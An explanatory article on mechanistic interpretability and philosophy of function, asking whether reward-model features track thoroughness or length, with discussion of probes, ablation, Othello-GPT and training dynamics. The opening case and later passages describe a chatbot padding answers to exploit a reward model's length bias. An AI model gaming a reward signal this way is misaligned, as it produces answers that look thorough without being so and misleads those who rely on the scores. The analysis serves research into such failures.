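# What determines the function of internal features in trained neural networks

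## What a feature is, and what it means to say it has a function

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers look for signals inside a network and state what each one is for, such as detecting curves in an image, tracking a person's age, or picking out helpful answers. Saying what a signal is for assigns it a function. This goes beyond describing when the signal rises and falls, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Philosophers of biology have disputed since the 1970s what makes such claims true of hearts and wings. Neural networks add a difficulty because no engineer designed their signals one by one.

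Suppose a company trains a reward model, a network that scores answers to users' questions, on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. Developers then use the scores to train a chatbot, which learns to write answers that score higher. Inside the reward model, researchers find a signal that rises with thorough answers and raises the score. The signal also rises with long answers, but thoroughness and length were hard to tell apart in the training pairs because thorough answers tend to be long. Then the chatbot writes an answer that makes a single point, restates it four times and adds a summary, and the signal rises as much as it does for a complete explanation. Is the signal a thoroughness detector that has made a mistake, or a length detector that is working correctly?

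The case is invented, but real cases resemble it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compared 1,000 high-reward pieces of reasoning with 1,000 low-reward ones and found that the high-reward ones were also longer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) isolated a "length / verbosity" signal in five reward models by comparing each model's internal state on short correct solutions to school mathematics problems (171 words on average) with its state on wordier versions of the same solutions (477 words). Wordier solutions usually also spell out more steps, and the paper describes what it varied as both "information density" and length.

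### From activations to a labelled feature

A network turns a text into lists of numbers, layer by layer. These numbers are its activations, and one list of them can be treated as a vector h with, typically, some thousands of entries. The usual reward model reads its score off the last such vector. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, write the score of answer x to prompt q as

r(q, x) = w · h(q, x) + b,

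where w is a list of learned weights and b a constant.

Gradient descent sets the weights by repeatedly moving every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error on the training examples. For preference pairs, the standard model takes the probability that people prefer answer x⁺ to answer x⁻ to be σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the score r(x) is w · h(x), where h(x) is the activation vector, the step for w is proportional to (1 − σ(w · Δh)) Δh, where Δh is h(x⁺) − h(x⁻). So a signal gains weight in the score if it is stronger in the preferred answer than in the rejected one, whatever property of the answer made it stronger. If the preferred answer is both longer and more thorough, the step is the same whether we describe the signal as tracking length or thoroughness.

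Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so the data may not distinguish a property related to quality from one that isn't. Liu and colleagues make the same point about length and confidence, which can both differ within one preference pair.

To find signals inside a network, researchers look for directions in the space of activations rather than at single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. A feature, in this sense, is a direction or pattern in the activations that one treats as a single signal. The most popular way to find features without deciding beforehand what to look for is a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network. Its encoder converts h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of fixed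 directions v, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training penalises poor reconstruction and keeps the list sparse, either by penalising the size of the entries, as *SteerRM* (2026) describes, or by keeping only the few largest, as Liu and colleagues do. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* used 16,384 features, roughly four times the number of dimensions in the layer. If we substitute the rebuilt vector into the formula for the score, feature j contributes zⱼ(w · vⱼ), which is how active the feature is multiplied by how far its direction moves the score.

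People or language models name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and writing down what those texts have in common. *SAFER* (2025), for instance, ran a reward model on chosen and rejected answers from a safety data set and labelled as safety-related only those features that received the top relevance rating. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) gives feature 36785 the label "Guidance and support" and a weight of +3.60 × 10⁻⁴ in the score. The passages printed with it include two friendly sign-offs, one ending in "Take care!" and one inviting the user to ask for more help. Someone who had read only those two might have labelled the feature "polite closing" instead.

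Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat feature labels as hypotheses that need testing. They cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave very different meanings to the same direction, depending on which data set the examples came from. The features themselves also vary with the autoencoder's training data.

The word "feature" has a second use that causes confusion here. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from well-known interpretability papers in which a feature is sometimes a thing in the network (a curve detector) and sometimes a thing in the picture (a curve). Philosophers call the internal signal the vehicle and the thing it stands for the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend this distinction because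 it separates the question of which part of the network carries a given content from the question of what content a given part carries. It is safest to keep "feature" for the vehicle and "property" for what is outside the network, so that the opening case has one feature and two candidate properties.

### Doing, being for and being about

Someone who studies the feature in the opening case can make three sorts of claim about it. The first describes what the feature does, for example that it rises by a certain amount when an answer doubles in length, and that the score rises with it. Researchers can support such claims by measurement or by ablation, in which they remove the signal to see what changes in the output. At this level the feature cannot be in error, because whatever it does on the padded answer is another fact about what it does.

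If we say that the feature is for picking out thorough answers, we are claiming that it has a function, which it could fail to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a man whose pineal gland cannot secrete melatonin. We call the gland defective because secreting melatonin is still its function. Philosophers call functions "normative" because there is a difference between working properly and not, though they usually mean nothing moral by the word.

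The claim that the feature is about thoroughness concerns its representational content. Something can have a function without having content, as a heart does. A representation's content determines when it is correct. If you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street and see it as a cat, you misrepresent the paper only because your inner state is about cats. If the state were about smallish pale moving things, it would be accurate. Content and error therefore have to be explained together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a crude theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. Both cats and crumpled paper cause the state, so on this theory it represents cats or crumpled paper and is accurate even when paper causes it.

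Anyone who names a feature only by listing what activates it is applying this crude theory. When the padded answer activates the feature, they have to expand the list to "thorough or long answers", so the feature's response to a text could never count as an error.

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in which the content of a state depends on the function of that state, or of the system that produces or uses it. If the feature's function is to carry information about thoroughness, then it is about thoroughness and its rise on the padded answer is a misrepresentation, but if its function is to carry information about length, the same rise is correct.

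The verdict therefore depends on which function we assign, and the philosopher Fred Dretske showed in 1986 how uncertain that can be. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards the oxygen-free sediment they need. A bar magnet held nearby makes them swim upwards to their death. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacterium's history seems to fit both functions. When the relevant facts fit two functions equally well, the function is indeterminate. The padded answer plays the same role for the reward model as the bar magnet does for the bacteria.

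### Three notions of function

There is no agreement about what gives a thing a function. The three main proposals are that function depends on the past, on how a system works now, or on somebody's purposes.

A selected-effect function is the effect of a trait that explains why traits of that kind were kept or spread in the past. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive and reproduce, so pumping is the function. Larry Wright gave the idea an early general form in the 1970s, in which the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. This definition is too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, the definition implies that his grip has the function of letting the current through. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied functions more closely to selection.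 In Neander's definition for physiology, an item's function is to do what items of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce and thereby caused natural selection to favour the genes behind it. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what ancestral hearts did. Some philosophers, including Justin Garson and Nicholas Shea, extend the idea to learning, so it might also apply to trained networks.

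A part's role function, a notion that goes back to Robert Cummins (1975), is what the part contributes to a capacity of the whole system, whatever the part's history. The heart's role is pumping when we explain circulation, and thumping when we explain how a doctor with a stethoscope can tell that a patient's rhythm is irregular. Role functions are the easiest of the three to establish in a network, because experiments on the present system are enough. But the notion has trouble accounting for malfunction. A part cannot have the role of doing something it is unable to do, so a part that breaks has a different role rather than failing at its old one. Some defenders reply that abnormal functioning is what is statistically unusual for parts of that type, while others hold that biology can do without the concept of malfunction.

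An artefact gets its function from what its designer or user means it to do. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) notes that the bent metal strip in a thermostat has the function of measuring temperature because someone put it there for that. The strip seems to lose this function if we put the thermostat to another use. Artefacts can also malfunction. But nobody placed the feature in the reward model the way an engineer placed the strip in the thermostat, so any artefact function the feature has must come indirectly, from the purpose of the whole model.

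### Three answers to the opening case

These notions lead to three answers to what fixes a feature's function. The first is the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of the inputs and feedback from which the model learned. On this view, a feature's function is whatever explains why training built and kept it. The second is the deployment conditions, meaning the inputs, tasks and purposes that the model meets, or would meet, in use. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) defends a version of this view, on which a component's function is what it contributes to the purpose for which people design, deploy or use the system. The third answer is that neither fixes a function. On this view, a feature has a causal role for each capacity to be explained, and saying what it is "really" for adds no information about the network.

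The answers about function often agree, which hides the difference between them. Changing the feature's training history and the model's use makes that difference visible. In one history, raters preferred thoroughness, and enough padded answers lost their comparisons to affect training. In another, hurried raters preferred whichever answer was longer. The model's use can also vary: the company uses it to pick helpful answers, or a later team uses the same network, unchanged, to flag replies too long for a phone screen. The table gives the verdict on the feature's rise for the padded answer.

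| What fixes the function | Raters preferred thoroughness; model picks helpful answers | Raters preferred length; model picks helpful answers | Raters preferred thoroughness; model flags overlong replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training distribution | mistaken | correct | mistaken |
| Deployment conditions | mistaken | mistaken | correct |
| Neither | no fact about error | no fact about error | no fact about error |

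The table is simpler than the original case, in which length and thoroughness went together in nearly every training pair. In that case, appealing to training may not settle which of the two the feature has the function of tracking, for the same reason as with the bacteria. It isn't clear that appealing to deployment would settle it either. If most answers in deployment are both long and thorough, we can say that the feature helps to pick helpful answers by tracking thoroughness, or by tracking length, which usually comes with it.

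An engineer repairing the model needs to know which description of the feature to accept. If the feature is a thoroughness detector that errs, the fault is in how the network computes it, and the natural remedy is more training on padded answers that people rejected. If it is a length detector that works correctly, the fault is in the score, which gives too much weight to length. Liu and colleagues repair the score in reward models by changing only the weights w, so that it depends less on length. The success of such an edit would not show that the feature was a length detector, because reducing the weight on an unreliable thoroughness detector would also lower the scores of padded answers, along with those of some good ones.

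An auditor can predict more from a feature's label if the label describes what the feature does than if it states the feature's function. As a description, "thoroughness" predicts a low value on padding and a high value on a short but complete proof, while "length" predicts the reverse. Four kinds of answer (long or short, thorough or not) would be enough to test this. As a claim about function, "thoroughness" predicts much less, because a feature whose function is to detect thoroughness may fail to detect it, perhaps on exactly the kinds of text that were missing from training. An auditor who wants to predict the feature's values therefore also needs a causal description that covers the texts in question.

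Lamparth and colleagues measure how much a reward model relies on length, confidence and other attributes, and they stress that the result depends on both the model and the set of answers used for the measurement. When they trained a small chatbot against a reward model with a penalty on length, its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

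## Showing that the model uses the signal

Researchers must show that the reward model uses the feature in the opening case before they can decide whether it is for thoroughness or for length. A role function or a deployment function requires the feature to contribute to the score now, and a selected-effect function requires it to have contributed during training. A signal that the model has always ignored therefore has no function on any of these views, however closely it correlates with some property of the text. Researchers usually test the finished model, so their results are only indirect evidence of what the signal did during training.

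*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four claims that people often conflate when they say that a system represents something. An internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages could use, and the system may actually use it. For example, a rat looking for food in a maze might have a brain state that carries information about the texture of the walls. That information doesn't help the rat find food, though it would become useful if the rat wanted to climb out. Signals leaving the retina contain useful information about which object is in view, but it isn't yet usable because the brain has to process the signals much further before it can act on it. A state can also carry information that is both useful and usable without anything downstream responding to it.

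### What a probe shows

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. They run the network on labelled inputs, record the activation vector h for each one, and fit the probe to predict the label Z from h, without changing the network itself. If the probe also does well on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property. The amount is the mutual information

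I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once we know the activations. The probe's average loss can't fall below H(Z | h), so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information. If half the answers are thorough, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about thoroughness.

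*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. No computation on a sentence can add information about the property, and the assumption ensures that none is lost. A powerful enough probe could therefore recover from the activations anything it could recover from the text, so we would learn little about the network from its success.

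Researchers often use only linear probes for this reason. A linear probe takes one weighted sum of the activations for each label, so it can only succeed if the information is in a simple format that a later layer could easily read. Its success still doesn't show that a later layer reads the information. Suppose a reward model encodes the language of an answer along a direction v, and the weights w that produce the score are perpendicular to v. A probe could identify the language perfectly, but w · v is zero, so the direction contributes nothing to the score.

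The information a signal carries also doesn't settle what the signal is about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if it did, Dretske's strict notion of information would rule out misrepresentation. Looser, statistical notions allow misrepresentation, but a signal can carry information in that sense about both thoroughness and length.

### Changing the signal

Researchers test whether a network uses a signal by changing the signal and measuring the effect on the output. In ablation, they set the signal to zero or to its average value over a set of inputs. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, say a padded answer and a complete explanation, and copy the signal from one run into the other while leaving the rest of that layer unchanged. If the padded answer's score moves towards the explanation's, this suggests that the signal carries part of the difference between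 them. In steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, h′ = h + αv, and increase α until the output changes.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also do this, so the researchers who found this feature checked that it activated most strongly only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present. When they then amplified the feature, the model answered a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself."

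The steering shows that the feature can control the output. But it may push the signal to values that no ordinary text would produce, so it doesn't show how much the model depends on the feature when answering an ordinary question about San Francisco. Ablating the feature on such questions would be a better test.

Write M(x) for the output on input x, such as the score, and M′(x) for the output on the same input after ablation. The average effect is then

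Effect(D) = Eₓ∼D [M(x) − M′(x)],

where E is the average over inputs x drawn from a set D. D fixes which inputs count and how often each kind occurs. Suppose that ablating a feature in a reward model lowers the score by 2 points on long explanations, makes no difference on one-line answers, and raises the score by 1 point on program code. The average effect then depends on the questions we choose:

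| Input set | Long explanations | One-line answers | Program code | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help-desk questions | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Quiz questions | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Programming questions | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 |

The model is the same in every row. In the last row, the effect is zero even though ablation changes nine in ten scores, because the gains and losses cancel. Averaging the absolute values of the changes gives 1.2 for that row.

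The replacement value can matter just as much. If the score is a weighted sum of features and we replace one feature with its average over D, the average change in the score over D is zero, whatever the feature's weight. Researchers who ablate this way need to measure the size of the individual changes, or the loss of accuracy, instead of the average change.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to show that a network uses the information it contains is an experiment with the board game Othello. Players take turns to place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. They gave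 it only lists of squares such as "A4", never the rules or a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves still erred only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, with one hidden layer, got as few as 1.7% wrong, while the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on the untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe may itself have computed the board. The comparison with the untrained network makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

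The edits were the more important test. Li and colleagues picked a square, for instance one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this at each later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the original board. They then took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves missed. Over 1,000 boards that can arise in legal play, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, both measured against the altered board. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Editing the signal therefore affected the predicted moves as a change to the board should, even for boards that could not have occurred in training.

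Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely resolved the concern about nonlinear probes. They labelled discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. Linear probes then got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% when the labels were colours. Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier edits had, with 0.10 errors on average.

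Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often had the right set of legal moves before the layer where the probes could read all 64 squares correctly. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors. They suggest that the network has several routes to a prediction, some of which don't need the full board. An edit can therefore change the output through one route even when the unedited prediction depended heavily on another.

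Later studies disagree about how much of the board models trained on Othello represent. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and report that all of them learned the board's layout, with very similar features. Decoding and feature similarity are evidence that the models contain this information, but not that they use it. In contrast, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that a network trained to predict moves, then trained further to output the board, often recovered only "enough of" it to work out the legal next moves. So some of what looks like a record of the discs may be closer to a record of which moves are available.

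The training games matter too. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compared networks trained on random games and on championship games. Two openings that lead to the same board should have the same legal continuations. The random-game network treated such openings alike, but the championship network did not for most pairs, and it broke down immediately when the experimenters replaced its moves with other legal ones. Yet Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had read the board from the championship network with an error as low as 9.4%, so those probes alone would not have revealed how differently the two networks behave.

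Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, report a case in which the effect of an ablation depends on the inputs. They looked for neurons that respond when a particular pattern of discs makes a particular move legal, and set them to zero in two sets of positions. That pattern made the move legal in the first set, and a different pattern did in the second. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions in the first set and 0.76% in the second. The size of the difference also depends on the measure. The average fall in probability was only twice as large in the first set (0.062 against 0.031).

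### Harding's conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these methods into a test of whether a network represents a property. She starts with a task, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
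- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input in the task.

A successful probe satisfies the first condition. For the second, Harding asks for an intervention that makes probes for the property less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations, so she uses many probes, preferably linear and small, to represent the ways they might. The intervention must then make the output worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, "is" and "are" should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention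 has disturbed something, but it gives no evidence that the model was using that information.

The third condition works in reverse. Suppose BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT now assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, it had misrepresented the word as a verb.

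We can try this on the padded answer. If the feature misrepresents the answer as thorough, then lowering the signal for thoroughness while holding the signal for length fixed should improve the score. But if the network uses a single direction for both properties, no intervention can change one signal without changing the other. What counts as an improvement also depends on the task, since a lower score is better if the task is to agree with raters who preferred thoroughness and worse if those raters preferred length.

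Harding accepts this consequence and calls her notion "task-relative". She stipulates the task instead of deriving it from the network's history. She notes that training would be a natural source for the task, but language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and people use them for tasks they weren't trained on. How often each input occurs also depends on the setting in which we evaluate the model.

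*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that defining representation relative to a task is acceptable for particular applications but not in a general account of representation. It also drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the condition redundant for its own purposes. These may be good reasons for dropping the condition when deciding whether a model has representations at all, but assigning a function to a feature still requires the possibility of error.

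### When the tests mislead

An intervention can change the output through a mechanism that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Suppose an activation vector has two entries. The first is 1 for thorough answers and −1 for others, but no later layer reads it. The second determines the score and is 0 for every ordinary answer. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1), where thorough answers have higher values. Copying the diagonal component from a thorough answer, (1, 0), into a padded one, (−1, 0), changes the padded answer's vector to (0, 1) and raises its score from 0 to 1. The direction therefore appears both to encode thoroughness and to control the score. Copying the entire vector reveals the mistake, because the score then stays at 0. Harding's requirement to leave other properties unchanged is meant to exclude such cases, but researchers can only check the properties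 they have thought of.

Ablation can also make a signal look unimportant when the network does use it. If either of two signals is enough to produce an output, removing only one leaves the output unchanged. In the Othello ablations, most targeted moves kept more than 10% of their original probability even in the positions where the effect was largest. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms that their method missed.

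The choice of inputs can hide an error in a signal's label. If researchers studied Othello-GPT only on positions with black to move, they would find a direction that matched black discs almost perfectly, and adding it to the activations would change the predicted moves as the label "black" implies. But with white to move, the same direction marks white discs. Nanda and colleagues' label, "mine", fits both cases. Annotators had the same problem with BERT when they gave one direction different meanings on different data sets. Those data sets were ordinary text, where it is much harder to know which inputs are missing.

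The features that researchers test may also not be the right units. Beckmann and Queloz list several problems with sparse autoencoders. A general feature may split into narrower ones. A narrower feature may also absorb some of a general feature's cases, so that a feature for words beginning with "s" does not activate on one such word that has its own feature. Some features may be statistical artefacts, and autoencoders yield features that look interpretable even from untrained networks. Beckmann and Queloz add that researchers are already proposing remedies.

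Othello allows a check on this, because we know what a complete set of board features would contain. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) cite a 2024 research report in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 such features. Cao and colleagues did recover board states with their own autoencoders. They also tried to detect illegal moves from how far the activations shift from one move to the next. By this measure, a random illegal move ranked above a random legal one 68% of the time with the raw activations, and about 75% of the time with the best of eight kinds of autoencoder. The choice of autoencoder therefore affected what they could detect. They leave it to future work to test whether these signals cause anything.

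Single neurons can be found without training a second network, but studying them doesn't settle whether the model uses a signal either. Singh and colleagues found that simple rules about the board predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer of Othello-GPT well enough to meet their standard. The remaining neurons may take part in computations spread over many neurons, in which case we would learn little about their functions by ablating them one at a time.

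Even a well-designed intervention on the right unit only shows what the signal does on the inputs tested. In the opening case, ablating the feature on the training pairs could show that it raises the score of the preferred answers, but nearly all of those answers were both long and thorough. Ablating it on short proofs and padded summaries could help separate length from thoroughness, but such answers were rare in training and may be common or rare in use. The formula for the average effect takes D as given, so a researcher who wants to infer a function from a causal role has to justify the choice of D on other grounds.

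## Tracing what training rewarded the signal for

Ablation can show what a signal does in a finished model, but it doesn't explain how the signal got there. If a feature's function depends on the training distribution, we need to know what the feature did during training that led gradient descent to strengthen it. We can calculate this exactly in a small enough model, but in a real network researchers have to reconstruct it from copies saved during training, estimates of how much each training example mattered, and training the network again on different data.

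### How a feature gets its weight

Take a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, r = Σ wᵢfᵢ. For each training pair, let Δfᵢ be the value of feature i in the preferred answer minus its value in the rejected one, and let Δr = Σ wᵢΔfᵢ be the difference in score. The standard loss, which Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, also use, is

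L = −E[log σ(Δr)],

where E is the average over the training pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A property that both answers always share therefore cancels out, and training never gives it any weight.

To find the update, we differentiate the loss. The derivative of −log σ(x) is −σ(−x), and Δr changes by Δfᵢ for each unit of change in wᵢ, so a downhill step of size η changes the weight by

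η E[σ(−Δr) Δfᵢ].

The factor σ(−Δr) is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong answer being preferred, so a pair changes the weights more when the model is more wrong about it.

The average covers only the training pairs, not answers the model scores after training. The raters' reasons affect it only through which answer they marked.

### Accuracy and length

Suppose the model has two features, accuracy and length, and the raters looked only at accuracy. In every training pair, the preferred answer is one unit more accurate than the rejected one. It is also one unit longer in 90% of pairs and one unit shorter in the other 10%. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) solves the same mathematical problem for a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels, where the animal's shape always identifies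 it and the background usually does.

Both weights start at zero, so σ(−Δr) is ½ for every pair. The first update to the accuracy weight is proportional to ½ × 1 = 0.5. For the length weight it is ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4, which is 80% as large.

As the accuracy weight grows, the model becomes more confident about every pair and the updates shrink. They shrink fastest for pairs in which the accurate answer is also the longer one, because both weights then favour it. Once the accuracy weight is large, σ(−Δr) is close to e^(−Δr), and the update to the length weight is proportional to

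0.9 e^(−w) − 0.1 e^(w),

where w is the length weight. This is zero when e^(2w) = 9, which gives w = ln 3, or about 1.1. At that point the model's remaining error is nine times as large on a pair whose accurate answer is shorter, and this exactly offsets the fact that such pairs are nine times rarer.

Nagarajan and colleagues' equations also give the weights during training. The table uses a step size of 0.1, and its last column shows how much longer an answer must be before it starts to outscore one that is one unit more accurate.

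| Steps (approximate) | Accuracy weight | Length weight | Extra length needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.5 units |
| 130 | 2 | 1.04 | 1.9 units |
| 970 | 4 | 1.14 | 3.5 units |
| 50,000 | 8 | 1.10 | 7.3 units |

The length weight rises slightly above 1.1 and then falls back towards it. Suppose we stop training when the accuracy weight is 4. Even with a length weight of 1.1, an inaccurate answer that is 5 units longer wins, because it gains 5.5 points for length and loses only 4 for inaccuracy. No training pair had a length difference that large. The model also ranks every training pair correctly from the first step, because the accuracy weight is always larger than the length weight. Its performance on the training data therefore gives no sign that length has any influence.

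The influence of length relative to accuracy declines with further training, but only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Raising the accuracy weight from 4 to 8 takes about fifty times as many steps. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that linear models approach their final balance of weights at this logarithmic rate whenever they can classify all the training data correctly.

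Because the features in this example are fixed, we can calculate how much each pair contributed to the length weight. When the accuracy weight reaches 4, the pairs whose accurate answer is longer have added 2.57 to the length weight, and the other pairs have subtracted 1.43. So the length weight comes from the pairs in which the longer answer was also the accurate one. Whether this history gives the length feature a function is a separate question.

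The relative importance of the pairs also changes during training. At the start, the exceptional 10% supply a tenth of the total push on the weights. When the accuracy weight reaches 4, they supply about half of the remaining push, because the model has almost stopped learning from the others. So we can't infer how much each kind of pair contributed from how often it occurred.

Suppose the accurate answer is longer in every pair. Then both features have the same Δf in every pair, so their weights receive the same updates. The gap between the two weights therefore stays at its initial value, which is zero if they start equal. Training on these pairs doesn't favor either property over the other, much as in the opening case.

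### What the small model leaves out

In the two-feature example, endless training would make length negligible compared with accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues show that this need not happen with realistic data. They took images of handwritten digits, added a colour cue that usually matched the correct class, and computed the classifier that linear training would approach in the limit. This classifier relied on the cue, and its accuracy on images with the cue reversed fell as the cue became more reliable in training. They explain that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more images. One that uses the cue for the majority has to fit only the exceptions by shape, which it can do with smaller weights overall.

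They also tested whether frequency alone affects neural networks. They made two copies of each image, one in which the cue agreed with the class and one in which it didn't, then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Although the duplicates added no new information, networks trained on the unbalanced set performed worse when the cue changed than networks trained on the balanced set.

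A real reward model differs from the example in another way, because gradient descent also changes the earlier layers that compute the features. The push on a parameter φ in those layers is proportional to

E[σ(−Δr) Σ wᵢ ∂Δfᵢ/∂φ].

Each feature's term in this sum is multiplied by its weight in the score, so a feature with zero weight contributes nothing. The preference data therefore reshape a feature more strongly if the score already depends on it.

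The size of an update also depends on how the model represents the answers. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) separates this size into the model's error on a pair and the distance between its internal states for the two answers. If the states are close together, the two answers' contributions to the update nearly cancel. A pair that differs by one subtle factual mistake can therefore change the model less than a pair with an obvious difference in style, even if the model is equally wrong about both.

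Real preference data slightly favor longer responses, and Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that training a chatbot on the resulting reward scores greatly amplifies this bias. But a length feature in a reward model may have formed before training on preference data, because developers usually build a reward model by adding a scoring layer to a language model that has already learned many features from predicting text.

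### Comparing saved copies

Developers often save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can compare these checkpoints to find out when a feature appeared and when the model began to use it. Matching features between checkpoints is difficult, because separately trained sparse autoencoders produce different lists of features. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it takes the activations of several checkpoints as input together and reconstructs each of them from one shared list.

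In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders with 16,384 features to follow three language models of about a billion parameters each through pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They tested the models on subject-verb agreement. One model, Pythia, went from chance to over 90% accuracy between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text.

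To measure when a feature mattered, they estimated how far setting it to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form. They did this at three checkpoints and divided each effect, ignoring its sign, by the sum of all three. The resulting shares for four of Pythia's features were:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
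| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The fragment "man", often as a noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular word fragments tended to matter early in training, and features for grammatical classes later. The model kept replacing features after its accuracy levelled off. The "man" feature mattered at the first and last checkpoints but hardly at all between them, so someone who compared only those two would have missed the gap.

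In BLOOM, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues found that features from early in training often covered one language and later ones covered several. A feature in the finished model may therefore have several predecessors, each with a different history.

Other researchers have found similar patterns in when features form. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders and report that most features begin to form around a specific point in training, and that more complex ones appear later. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used sparse autoencoders and found that features for particular subjects emerged at clear thresholds in training time and model size.

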